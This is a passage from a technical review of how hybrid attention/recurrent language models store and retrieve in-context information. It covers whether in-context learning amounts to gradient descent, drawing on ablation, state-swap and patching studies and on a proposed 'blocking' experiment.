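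Removal experiments also need a control, because removing any large part of a network does harm. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) includes such a control for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Removing the model's 6 attention layers reduced its MMLU score from 48.9% to 21.4%, and removing its 18 Gated DeltaNet layers reduced it to 25.0%. Both scores are close to guessing. Across five benchmarks, removing 6 random layers did about as much damage as removing the attention layers, and removing 18 random layers did about as much as removing all the Gated DeltaNet layers. A collapse in accuracy therefore can't by itself show that a layer type has a special function.

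The difference was clearer in perplexity. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, a parallel hybrid with equal numbers of attention and Mamba-2 branches, disabling attention raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.6 to 17.7, while disabling Mamba-2 raised it to 295. The recurrent branches matter more for ordinary prediction, even though disabling either kind severely lowers the exam scores. But this doesn't show which in-context information the recurrent branches use, because Mamba-2 also does much of the local processing that any prediction needs.

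### Separating the two memories

A less destructive method leaves every layer working and restricts only the model's memory. As a hybrid processes a text, its attention layers store each token's key and value in a cache, and its recurrent layers update their states. The experimenter can then delete either the cache or the recurrent states before running the complete model on the question.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B with only the attention cache or only the recurrent state. The models had to return a value from a small dictionary or an item from a list. With only the attention cache, they kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy. With only the recurrent state, they got every question wrong, even when the lists and dictionaries were short, so the recurrent state running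 out of room can't be the reason.

The result was the opposite when the text specified how to answer. When it told the model to answer only in a particular language and the question was in another, the recurrent state alone preserved 70% to 80% of normal accuracy, while the cache alone preserved about 1%. The models also maintained a persona, such as a particular style of speaking, three to five times as well with the state as with the cache.

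A model could recall an instruction without following it. When told to answer in French and left with only the cache, it replied "Hello!" to a greeting, but correctly answered "French" when asked which language it was supposed to use. With only the recurrent state, it replied "Bonjour!" to the greeting.

Deleting one memory creates a combination that never occurs in normal use. To avoid this, Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from a second. Each text contained its own dictionary and specified a different language for the answer. In at least 99% of cases, the model returned the value from the first text in the language specified by the second. Both memories came from normal texts, so damage from missing information is unlikely to explain the result.

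The recurrent state does retain something about individual words. After a list including "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state often claimed that "sleep" had been in the list. They also often claimed to have seen "sunlight" after "sunflower" and "moonlight", but seldom did so if the listed words contained only "sun" or only "light". These errors would be expected if the state added up features of the words without keeping each combination distinct. They resemble the fuzzy memory of pure Mamba models in the phone-book test.

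The swap is limited as a test of retrieval because it shows only which memory determines the answer when the two conflict. The recurrent state might favour the value from its own dictionary, but less strongly than attention favours the value from the other. The model would then always give attention's answer, and a researcher who counted only answers would wrongly conclude that the state had no effect.

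Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, applied a similar restriction to long documents and trained models to depend less on attention. They tested Qwen3.5-4B with both memories and with each alone, before and after fine-tuning on question answering:

| Training | Both memories | Attention only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
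| Fine-tuning with extra training on the state | 38.5% | 23.7% | 22.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at using attention but no better at using its state. The extra training also required the model to answer with attention to the document blocked, so it could get information about the document only through the recurrent state. Accuracy with the state alone then more than quadrupled. The state evidently had room for useful information, but ordinary training did little to reward storing it there or reading it out. Toy models trained on recall showed a similar gap between what their state could hold and what they learned to do with it.

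Lee and colleagues didn't test what kind of information the retrained state contains. The model might have learned to look up facts by key, or to keep a better summary from which it can often infer the answer. The extra training helped much more on long documents (8.0 points) than on short ones (0.2 points), which fits either explanation.

Their results before fine-tuning favour the summary. Using attention alone, the model kept 63% of its normal accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the document and 46% when it didn't. It kept 60% when a question needed one piece of evidence and 50% when it needed several. This suggests the recurrent state matters more for combining information than for copying it, although the differences are modest and may be partly because some questions are harder.

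### Following a key from one lookup to the next

The experiments so far treat each memory as a whole. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, followed one piece of information through the layers of twelve models, using questions that require two lookups:

> The ball belongs to Alice. Alice is in the garden. Where is the ball?

The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model must first find that she owns the ball and then use her name as the key for the second lookup.

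The researchers took the model's internal vector at the last token of one story and copied it into another story at the same layer. In the first story, the ball belongs to Alice and line 14 places her in the office. The second story asks about a pen. Its facts place Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen (on line 14) and Carol in the hall. What the model favours after the copy depends on what the vector contained:

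| Content of the copied vector | Place the model should favour |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office |
| The key, "Alice" | Garden |
| A pointer to line 14 | Kitchen |

None of these predicts the hall, so the hall serves as the baseline. If a copied vector makes all the places more likely, comparing the other places with the hall cancels out that increase.

Kale and colleagues copied vectors at the input of every layer, using 200 generated stories with 17 facts each. Nemotron-H-8B, one of the hybrids, has 52 layers, of which 4 are attention, 24 are Mamba-2 and the rest are feedforward. In a version of the task with letter codes and numbers instead of people and places, the effect of the key increased up to layer 40, the last attention layer. A vector copied just before this layer multiplied the odds of the key's answer against the baseline by about 3. The line number multiplied the odds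 by only about 1.4. A vector copied just after layer 40 favoured the first story's finished answer, and the effect of the key was gone.

Layer 40 therefore uses the key to find the answer. In all twelve models, the key had its strongest effect immediately before the layer that contributed most to the answer. In all five sequential hybrids, that layer was an attention layer, and attention layers accounted for 88% to 96% of the rise towards the finished answer.

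The researchers also located the lookup within layer 40. Changing the outputs of only 8 of its 32 heads reproduced almost all of the effect of copying the vector, and holding all 32 at their original outputs removed the effect. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from the first story also removed most of it, which shows that the heads look up the key among the second story's facts.

Kale and colleagues tested what the recurrent layers contribute before this point by using two versions of the first story that differed only in whether the key was Alice or Bob. In the Alice version, they replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers at the last token with those from the Bob version. They then copied the resulting vector into the second story.

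In Granite-H, another sequential hybrid, replacing the output of a single recurrent layer reduced the lookup of Alice's place to 18% of its normal strength and raised the lookup of Bob's place to 20% of its strength when Bob is the key. In Nemotron-H, replacing the outputs of three recurrent layers left 10% of Alice's lookup and created 31% of Bob's. Replacing three other recurrent layers, chosen because they seemed to add little to the key, created almost as much of Bob's lookup (26%) but left most of Alice's intact. The key therefore seems to be concentrated in one recurrent layer in Granite-H and spread over many in Nemotron-H.

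Kale and colleagues trained probes to read the key from the vector at the last token. In all five sequential hybrids, the probes' accuracy rose most at an attention layer. This suggests that attention also does much of the first lookup, from the ball to Alice, though a probe can't show that the layer caused the rise. Recurrent layers would then pass on the retrieved key and perhaps strengthen it, which is different from both toy mechanisms.

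### Reading a fact after the last attention layer

Nemotron-H has five Mamba-2 layers after its last attention layer. The answer is usually determined before these layers, but each has its own state, built up as the model processed the facts, and could in principle use it for a lookup like the one in toy recall models.

Kale and colleagues tested this by changing the stored facts. The model read a story that placed Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, with a question about Alice's ball. At the last token, they replaced the states of the five layers with states from another prompt, which contained the same people and places but asked about Carol's cup. That prompt agreed with the original story in one run and swapped Alice's and Bob's places in the other.

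The two runs should give the same result if the five layers ignore the stored facts, but the exchanged version should make the kitchen more likely if the layers look up Alice. In Nemotron-H, the exchanged version multiplied the odds of the kitchen against the garden by an average of 2.7 and raised them in all 200 stories. In three other hybrids, the factor was between 1.3 and 1.7.

Swapping two places unrelated to the question had almost no effect (a factor of 1.06 in Nemotron-H). When the lines were rearranged so that Alice's new place no longer appeared on her original line, the answer still moved towards the place stored with her name, so the layers find the fact by its key rather than its position.

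These shifts didn't change the model's first choice in normal use. If attention has made the garden 20 times as likely as the kitchen, multiplying the kitchen's odds by 2.7 still leaves the garden about 7 times as likely. When the researchers skipped the last attention layer's update at the final token, exchanging the facts raised the share of stories in which the kitchen replaced the garden as Nemotron-H's top answer by 22 percentage points. The increase was 1.4 points in the hybrid with the weakest effect.

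### Why removal can miss this

Kale and colleagues also tried removing the same five layers. Replacing the layers' outputs at the last token with averages from other prompts lowered Nemotron-H's accuracy from 69.8% to 67.3%. Setting the outputs to zero lowered it to 50.7%. The layers' apparent importance therefore depends heavily on the method of removal.

Neither result shows whether the recurrent layers can look up a fact. Replacing their outputs with averages does little harm because attention has usually found the answer already, so a second lookup is redundant. Replacing them with zeros does more harm, but perhaps only because later layers never receive zeros in normal use.

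Exchanging two stored facts avoids both problems. The model produced the new state from a similar text, and that state differs from the control only in the facts of interest. A layer that reads those facts should shift the odds in a predictable direction, even if another layer has already found the answer. Measuring odds also reveals effects too weak to change the model's top answer.

This helps reconcile the experiments. Michalak and Abreu counted correct answers, as did Afendulev and colleagues, so they could have missed a weak recurrent lookup. Disabling all attention may also stop a recurrent lookup indirectly, if attention normally supplies the key. But the studies mostly used different models, some of which may have no recurrent lookup.

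Three of the seven hybrids that Kale and colleagues tested showed no such lookup. One was RecurrentGemma-9B, whose recurrent layers keep a plain vector instead of a matrix of keys and values, so they have no direct way to search by key. The other two, Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, showed no lookup even though their Mamba-2 layers are suitable for it. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 does read the stored facts, although NVIDIA made it by pruning and distilling the 12B model. It isn't known why only some models with suitable layers use them in this way.

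The type of fact also matters. Nemotron-H reads places from these states, but swapping the states had almost no effect when the answers were room numbers. Shortening each number to a single token didn't change this, so answer length can't explain the difference. Toy recall models show no comparable restriction, but researchers train them on arbitrary tokens that all play the same role.

### Retrieval and learning a task

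The recurrent lookup is the closest match to toy recall found so far in a hybrid. In both cases, a Mamba layer stores a value under a key and later retrieves it with a query. But the two could differ in how the fact gets into the state. In the toy models, the layer's own short convolution usually joins the key to the value. In Nemotron-H, the layers that perform the lookup come after all the attention layers, so attention may have joined "Alice" to "garden" before they store anything. The recurrent layers would then only store and retrieve the association.

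Patching could settle which component joins the name to the place. An experimenter could change the name only in the short convolution's input, as Wang and colleagues did in Mamba-130M, and check whether the layer still stores the place under the original name. A second test would block attention from the place back to the name while the model reads the fact. If the model could still look up the place by name, an earlier recurrent layer or the convolution must have joined the two.

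Recurrent layers in hybrid models may still use the recall mechanism found in toy state-space models, but probably as a secondary route. Attention does most of the exact retrieval in the hybrids tested so far, so a recurrent lookup found in one of them may not account for much of the model's accuracy.

Learning a task from examples is a separate question, and there is less evidence on it. The language and persona experiments show that a recurrent state can control how a model answers. Similarly, Paulo and colleagues switched RWKV to French by editing its state. But the models could already produce French, so the state only had to select an existing skill rather than store a new one.

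Even for selecting a known task, how much each kind of layer contributes seems to depend on the task. The recurrent state controlled the output language in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, but for tasks such as naming capitals, the effective function vectors in Hymba and Zamba2 were mainly in attention. This may be because a language instruction applies to every word of the answer, while a function vector acts at a single token. The models also differ, so a direct comparison would require running both tests on the same model.

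Recurrent layers may be better suited to learning from many examples than to exact lookup, because a sum over examples doesn't require the model to keep them separate. This is consistent with the state's larger role in questions that need several pieces of evidence. Lee and colleagues let models retry questions with their failed attempts in the prompt. On questions that needed several pieces of evidence, models with the extra training on the state corrected an average of 57.6% of their errors across different attempt limits, compared with 27.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the models could use both attention and the state in this test, so the improvement doesn't show that they learned from the failures through the state.

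A better test would be to delete the attention cache after a prompt with flipped labels, then ask the model to classify a new message, listing the permitted labels so that it doesn't have to retrieve them. If it still gave flipped answers, its recurrent state would have to contain the new rule. Repeating or reordering the examples could then show whether the state changes like a running sum or follows the delta rule.

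## Does the gradient-descent reading hold for models trained on language?

Kimi K3 and the Qwen3.5 models contain layers that follow the delta rule, so in one sense they take a gradient step at every token they read. That alone doesn't mean they learn a task from its examples by gradient descent. The gradient-descent reading runs together three claims:

- A layer's update has the form of a gradient step on some loss.
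- Training makes that loss the error on the task in the prompt, such as the gap between a predicted label and the one given.
- The whole model's predictions change from example to example as they would under gradient descent on those examples.

In toy regression, the form of the update, the task and the predictions are hard to separate, because the prompt contains only inputs and labels and the model only has to predict a label. In a language model, the form of the update provides very little information about the task or the predictions.

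### What the form of the update guarantees

At each token, a delta-rule layer with state $S$ takes one step on the loss

$$\tfrac12\lVert Sk - v\rVert^2.$$

The layer uses learned weights to compute the key $k$ and the value $v$ from the token's representation. The architecture doesn't require $k$ to represent an example's input or $v$ to represent its label. At "Lima" in "Peru: Lima", the weights might produce a key that represents "Peru" and a value that represents "Lima", or a key that represents "colon" and a value that represents "capital letter". The update is an exact gradient step in both cases, and would be even with random weights.

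Mamba-2 passes the same test, although it has no delta rule. Von Oswald and colleagues show that gated linear attention, the family to which Mamba-2 belongs, takes a gradient step on

$$-\,v\cdot Sk + \frac{1-\gamma}{2\beta}\lVert S\rVert^2.$$

A step of size $\beta$ turns $S$ into $\gamma S + \beta v k^\top$, which is the decayed sum. The decay comes from the penalty on the size of $S$. Without that penalty, the loss falls without bound as the state grows. The gradient has no term for the difference between the state's prediction and the value that arrived, so this form of gradient descent does not correct errors.

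A statement that applies to both the decayed sum and the delta rule can't be evidence for one over the other. A layer's update rule also doesn't determine how a deep model behaves. Sushma and colleagues' construction takes several true gradient steps by stacking layers that only compute sums, and a stack of delta-rule layers could use its updates for grammar while other layers infer the task.

### The dispute over transformers

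Researchers first argued about this for transformers. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, started from an identity. Gradient descent on a linear layer adds the product of an error signal $e_i$ and an input $x_i$ to the weights for each training example, so afterwards the layer computes

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)x = W_0x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The last sum is linear attention, with the error signals as values. Read from right to left, the identity means that linear attention to the examples in a prompt is equivalent to a temporary change of weights. To apply it, Dai and colleagues had to drop the softmax and treat the attention values as "meta-gradients", although those values need not be the errors of any prediction.

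They supported this with experiments on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification datasets. They compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples, one step per example, in the same order, changing only the weights that produce keys and values. The prompt also corrected 86% of the queries that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger. The two methods shifted the attention layers' outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with roughly zero for random shifts. Fine-tuning also made the model's attention weights on the query more similar to those of the prompted model.

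The overlap in corrected answers is weaker evidence than it looks. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. Prompting corrected 91.8% of the reviews that fine-tuning corrected, but it got 92.7% of all the reviews right, so an overlap of that size could occur without a shared mechanism. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by only 3 points, compared with 22 for prompting, a large difference for two supposedly equivalent procedures.

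Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reran the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to unit length before subtracting the output without examples, which can make unrelated changes look similar. For example, if two procedures add unrelated random vectors to the original output $z$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$, the scaled differences share a component along $-z$. Their cosine similarity is 0.25, higher than either average in the original study. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

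They then repeated the measurement on models with random weights, which can't learn in context. On four of five datasets, the untrained model's outputs were at least as similar as the trained model's. The result was less clear with a corrected measure for attention weights. The trained model scored higher on three datasets, including one where it scored 0.31 and the untrained model scored 0.05. Even so, most of the original similarity apparently comes from the architecture and the way similarity was measured.

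Deutch and colleagues also point out that information flows differently in fine-tuning than it does during in-context learning. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers computed, whereas in fine-tuning its gradient comes back through the later layers. They tried a variant of gradient descent that updates each layer using only that layer's next-token prediction. This raised output similarity from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low, and they couldn't rule out that larger updates caused the rise.

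Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested LLaMA-7B on four classification datasets. They compared prompting with one to eight examples to fine-tuning on the same examples for 200 epochs, updating either the whole model or only the value weights in a single middle or deep layer. They measured accuracy over the full vocabulary, the overlap between the ten most probable tokens, and a version of that overlap that takes the probabilities into account. Prompting and fine-tuning differed on all three. Outputs were far more similar between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between a prompt and a fine-tuned model.

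One of their own checks weakens this result. They compared models fine-tuned at different learning rates and for different numbers of epochs, and most pairs overlapped little after the start of training, so this measure would not count most pairs of gradient-descent runs as equivalent. The fine-tuning also ran for two hundred epochs on eight examples, far more than the one or few steps in the toy constructions.

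Shen and colleagues also argued against the gradient-descent reading on the basis of example order. Gradient descent on a whole batch can't depend on the order of the examples, but LLaMA's answers do. In reply to an earlier version of the paper, Deutch and colleagues objected that gradient descent taken one example at a time does depend on order, and that Dai and colleagues had used it that way. Shen and colleagues did test stepwise variants and found the prompted model more sensitive to order than any of them. But a stepwise method's sensitivity depends on its step size, so this result rules out only the settings they tested.

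The dispute weakened the idea that a prompt acts like fine-tuning of the transformer's own weights. It had little effect on the more modest idea that a model fits a small linear predictor held in its activations, which is the idea the toy experiments concern. Shen and colleagues tried to test this second idea with single-layer fine-tuning, but they had to guess where such a predictor might be, and they acknowledge that they couldn't search every set of weights.

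### Which objections carry over to state-space models

The transformers in the toy studies learned regression because researchers trained them on regression, but a language model's training data contain few clean lists of inputs and labels. This objection applies fully to the recurrent models of Zucchet, Sushma, Grazzi and Jiang and colleagues.

The objection to hand-built weights applies only partly. Some transformer constructions use key and query matrices that would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, and Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA's actual matrices are much denser. But the small recurrent networks did reach the constructed solutions when trained from random weights. Sparsity is also a doubtful test, because rotating the coordinates of the representation fills the matrices with non-zero entries without changing what the layer computes.

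The step size is also a problem. In one transformer construction it is $\eta/N$, so the weights would have to change with the number of examples, $N$. Recurrent models partly address this. In Mamba, decay keeps the sum from growing once the prompt is longer than the layer's memory. *Learning in the Recurrent State* (Tian, Sushma and colleagues, 2024), the later version of Sushma and colleagues' construction, proposes that normalization between layers compensates for this growth in models that read texts of varying length. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it in a language model.

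The constructions of Jiang and colleagues and Tian and colleagues also require an input and its label to be in the same token or in adjacent ones, which is rare in text. But the argument from order does not apply here, because both the delta rule and a decayed sum depend on order.

### Language models with a learning rule built in

Some recurrent language models have layers that take gradient steps by design. The table gives the loss and update for each of these layers, with Mamba-2 for comparison.

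| Layer | Loss | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | $-v\cdot Sk$, plus a penalty on size | $\gamma S + vk^\top$ |
| DeltaNet | $\tfrac12\lVert Sk-v\rVert^2$ | $S - \beta(Sk-v)k^\top$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | The same, after decay | $\gamma S - \beta(\gamma Sk-v)k^\top$ |
| RWKV-7 | No single recall error | Erases under one key, writes under another |
| TTT-Linear | $\tfrac12\lVert \mathrm{norm}(Sk)-(v-k)\rVert^2$ | One gradient step per token, computed in batches of 16 |
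| MesaNet | Squared error over all tokens so far, with decay and a penalty | The exact minimum |

RWKV-7 starts from the delta rule but can erase with one key and write with another, and it gives each channel of the state its own learning rate. When the two keys differ, the update no longer reduces the error on any one key-value pair. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* reports that the learned factors that turn the ordinary key into the erasing key range from about −5.3 to 9.4. Under the plain delta rule, these factors would be roughly equal across channels, so training evidently moved at least some channels well away from it.

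The paper also gives a reason other than learning from examples to want such an update. It proves that RWKV-7 can recognize every regular language with a fixed number of layers, which recurrent models with diagonal updates can't do under standard assumptions in complexity theory. A model that can swap items in its state can track who holds what through a series of exchanges. If delta-rule models predict text better than Mamba-2, this ability could be part of the reason.

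Test-time-training layers generalize the delta rule by replacing the matrix $S$ with a small learner. TTT-Linear uses a linear learner, and TTT-MLP uses a neural network with a hidden layer. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) explains that the learner's "fast weights" serve as the recurrent state and change at every token to bring the learner's output for the key closer to the value. The "slow weights", which produce the keys and values, stay fixed after training.

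MesaNet keeps running sums of $vk^\top$ and $kk^\top$ and uses an iterative solver to compute its exact fit from them. With zero solver steps, it would be ordinary gated linear attention.

Layers that more closely resemble gradient descent don't consistently do better on language. When von Oswald and colleagues trained models on the same data, MesaNet had lower perplexity than Mamba-2, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and a transformer at 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters. But when Tian and colleagues compared models of 124 to 134 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, TTT-Linear had a perplexity of 17.51, worse than Mamba-2's 15.77. Tian and colleagues' own layer, which they designed to take one gradient step on the examples in a prompt, reached 16.77. Gated DeltaNet-2, which erases and writes with separate gates, was best at 15.10. The best variant in *Modular TTT* (2026), a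 study of which components of test-time-training layers help, performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet at 410 million and 1.45 billion parameters.

### Test-time training as linear attention

The argument about transformers later extended to layers deliberately designed to use gradient descent. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue that such layers don't store keys and values for later retrieval, even if their designers intended them to. They tested LaCT on language modeling and on generating new views of a scene, and ViTTT on image classification.

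The most surprising experiment reversed the gradient, so that each update made the fit to the keys and values worse. A LaCT language model trained from scratch this way had a perplexity of 16.19, slightly better than the 16.43 it had with the normal gradient. Using keys in place of queries gave 16.18. In an already trained model, taking extra gradient steps per update improved the layer's fit but made the model's predictions worse.

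They also show that if the learner ends in a linear layer $W$ on top of features $\phi$, its output after one step is

$$\phi_{t+1}(q)\,\big(W_t + \phi_t(k)^\top g\big), \qquad g = -\eta\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\,\text{output}}.$$

This has the form of linear attention with $g$ as the value. They then simplified LaCT piece by piece until it was standard linear attention. Updating only the last layer improved perplexity to 15.93, and the fully simplified version had a perplexity of 16.80, so the components that distinguish LaCT from linear attention do little to improve perplexity.

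How much we can learn about gradient descent from this depends on the loss. LaCT and ViTTT use the product of output and value, so $g$ is $\eta v$ and the layer adds up values without computing an error. With a squared error, $g$ is $\eta$ times the gap between the value and the prediction. The theorem covers this case too, but the "value" in the attention formula then depends on everything the state has stored. Both cases are correctly called linear attention, but the name doesn't distinguish the running sum in the first from the delta rule in the second.

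Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, responds specifically to the gradient-reversal result. With the product loss, a layer that climbs the gradient computes the same outputs as one that descends it, provided the final fast weights start with the opposite sign and the next layer reads them with the opposite sign. A model trained from scratch can learn the flipped version, so equal performance is not evidence for or against memory in these layers.

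A squared error doesn't have this symmetry, because climbing its gradient increases the error with each repetition. Hu trained a small classifier with such a layer to sort inputs into eight classes from 12 labelled examples. It reached 79.5% accuracy with descent and 70.4% with ascent, so the direction matters here, though the surrounding weights evidently compensated for most of the harm from ascent.

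The extra-steps experiment bears more directly on whether a layer's loss is the task's error. If it were, reducing that loss further should improve performance, but performance declined. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the model having learned to work with a fixed number of steps, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

### What trained test-time-training layers do

Hu also measured what the gradient step contributes in three pretrained language models: TTT-Linear with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and TTT-MLP with 760 million. The TTT layers in these models normalize their prediction, scaling it to a fixed length and then multiplying each channel by a learned gain, before comparing it with the target.

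While all the gains are equal, the part of the gradient that comes from the prediction could only make the prediction longer or shorter. Normalization undoes such changes, so that part cancels almost exactly. The gains are equal when training starts, so any contribution the prediction makes to a trained model's updates must come from training. The size of that contribution is therefore one of the few measurements that concern more than the form of the update. In the three models, the prediction's part of the gradient was 25% to 32% as long as the whole gradient.

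To see whether it matters, Hu altered the updates of the two TTT-Linear models while they read about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*:

| Update | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Without the prediction's part | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Same, with the original step length | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Reversed | 2,596 | 1,530 |

The models depend heavily on updating their state, but only about 3% of their perplexity depends on the prediction's part of the update. The remaining update is still a kind of error correction rather than a plain sum, because with equal gains it shrinks to zero once the prediction points in the same direction as the target. The 3% therefore doesn't measure how much of what the layers do is error correction. Average perplexity would also hide a large effect on the few tokens where a new association has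 to replace an old one.

The penalty for removing the prediction was small or negative early in each 2,048-token window and generally larger later. A layer that uses the prediction to clear old associations would produce this pattern, but so would any error that builds up. Hu didn't test text in which a fact changes, and used a single book that the models may have seen in training.

So a trained layer can make some use of its own prediction. But the layer predicts a value vector that it defines itself, and nobody has shown that this vector represents the label in a few-shot prompt.

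### Indirect evidence from pretrained Mamba and RWKV

No published study seems to have tested whether a pretrained Mamba, RWKV or hybrid model learns from the examples in its prompt by gradient descent. Existing tests use models trained on synthetic tasks. Tian and colleagues compared their layer's weights with the gradient-descent solution after training it on regression, but after training it on text they reported only its performance. They leave whether such layers stay close to gradient descent at scale to future work. Zhang and Xing tested the main alternative, their Bayesian account, on synthetic time series and a character-level Markov benchmark, not on a pretrained language model.

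Reading the weights of a pretrained Mamba wouldn't be enough to tell whether it takes one gradient-descent step from zero weights or does a soft lookup, because both require the same match between the query and the stored inputs.

Pióro and colleagues successfully averaged states from groups of four examples that the model had read separately, which is slightly more informative evidence. Under an error-correcting rule, what the model learned from earlier groups should change how it writes later ones into its state, and reading the groups separately removes that influence. Removing it did no visible harm, which fits a sum better than sequential correction. However, the tasks were ones like naming capitals, where four examples are probably enough to select a skill the model already has, leaving little to correct.

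Besides steering RWKV, Paulo and colleagues trained a probe for each layer of pretrained Mamba and RWKV models to predict the next token from that layer's activations. The predictions improved towards the last layer, as they do in transformers. This resembles Grazzi and colleagues' finding that a regression-trained Mamba reduces its error layer by layer, but it is much weaker evidence for an iterative learning algorithm. Predictions improve with depth even on text that contains no examples, because later layers add grammar and facts. A model that identified a task in its early layers and retrieved the answer in its late ones would show the same improvement.

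The probe would provide evidence about gradient descent only if it isolated what the examples contribute. One could give the model examples with flipped labels, measure its preference between the two labels after every layer, and subtract its preference without examples. Any such comparison would need Deutch and colleagues' untrained models as a baseline.

### A test that could decide

Repeating and reordering single examples distinguishes some of the rival algorithms, but decay and saturating probabilities make the results harder to interpret. A better test would check whether the model learns nothing from an example whose label it already predicted, since this property distinguishes error correction from the other algorithms. Psychologists call the resulting effect in animal learning "blocking".

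Take two invented words, A and B, and examples that label either A alone or both together:

> zorb: plus
>
> zorb mip: plus
>
> mip:

The quantity to measure is the log-odds of "plus" against "minus" after "mip". If "zorb" already predicts "plus", an error-correcting learner should strengthen the association between "mip" and "plus" only slightly, while a purely additive learner should strengthen it as much as if "zorb" did not predict "plus".

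The table shows how strongly each learner favours plus for "mip" when the prompt contains three lines with "zorb" alone and three with both words. The control prompt uses an unrelated word in place of "zorb" on the three lines where "zorb" appears alone. The running sum and the delta rule use a step size of 0.3, and the Bayesian learner does linear regression with prior and noise variances of 1.

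| Learner | Control | "zorb" lines first | "zorb" lines last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Delta rule | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Bayesian update | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Lookup, exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup, nearest match | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The delta rule produces blocking only when the lines about "zorb" alone come before the lines with both words, because lines about "zorb" alone don't change what is stored for "mip". The Bayesian learner fits all the lines together, so it produces blocking in either order. A sum and a lookup don't produce blocking. Doubling the number of lines with both words distinguishes the two, because it doubles the sum but doesn't change the lookup.

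The comparison still works with decay if each order has its own control, with the lines in the same positions. Decay lowers the sum when the lines with both words come early, but it lowers the control's sum equally.

Taking several gradient steps on the whole set of examples, one per layer, would also produce blocking in both orders. With a step size of 0.1, two steps give "mip" 0.33, compared with 0.42 in the control. An experimenter could distinguish this from another way of reaching the Bayesian answer by pushing the model's estimate for "mip" towards minus in a middle layer. If the model uses gradient descent, the following layers should undo part of the push, in proportion to its size. If the Bayesian update works by such steps, the two accounts describe the same computation, so no test will distinguish them.

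If blocking occurred only when "zorb" came first, it would be easy to explain in Gated DeltaNet, where what a layer writes to its state depends on what the state already holds. A Mamba layer's write can't depend on its own state, so if Mamba showed the same pattern, an earlier layer would have to read out the current prediction and pass the remaining error to a later one. Replacing one layer's state at a time, just after the "zorb" lines, with that layer's state from the control prompt would show which layer holds the information that causes the blocking.

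The experiment needs several checks before anyone interprets it:

- The invented words must have no preferred label without examples, and lines with other words should keep plus and minus equally common. Every prompt should have the same length, within the range the model saw in training.
- Lines with both words must make the model favour plus for "mip" in the control. If they don't, the model is treating "zorb mip" as a unit, perhaps because the short convolution merges the words, and blocking has nothing to act on.
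- The key for "zorb" should be nearly the same on every line. In Hu's simulation of one old and one new association, the delta rule's preference for the new one fell from 0.999 with identical keys to 0.128 with the noisiest. A missing effect in DeltaNet could mean that the keys had shifted.
- Test-time-training layers compute the gradients for 16 tokens from the same starting state, so the two kinds of lines have to fall in different batches. Their effective steps are also small. In the smaller TTT-Linear model, the typical value per layer ran from 0.001 to 0.04, and a plain delta rule would need between about 16 and 500 repetitions to close half of a gap at those sizes.
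- In hybrids, the experimenter should delete the attention cache after the examples, so that only the recurrent state can carry what the model learned.

The test should start with the models that von Oswald and colleagues trained on identical data, because the rule inside each layer is known. If Mamba-2, DeltaNet and MesaNet gave the same pattern, the layer's rule would evidently not determine how the whole model learns from examples. If they gave different patterns, we could compare a pretrained Mamba or RWKV with them.

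A pretrained model may also have learned from ordinary text that one sufficient explanation makes another less likely. It could then show blocking through something closer to reasoning than to a learning rule. Such reasoning would presumably produce blocking in either order, so blocking that appears only when "zorb" comes first would be the hardest result to explain without step-by-step error correction.
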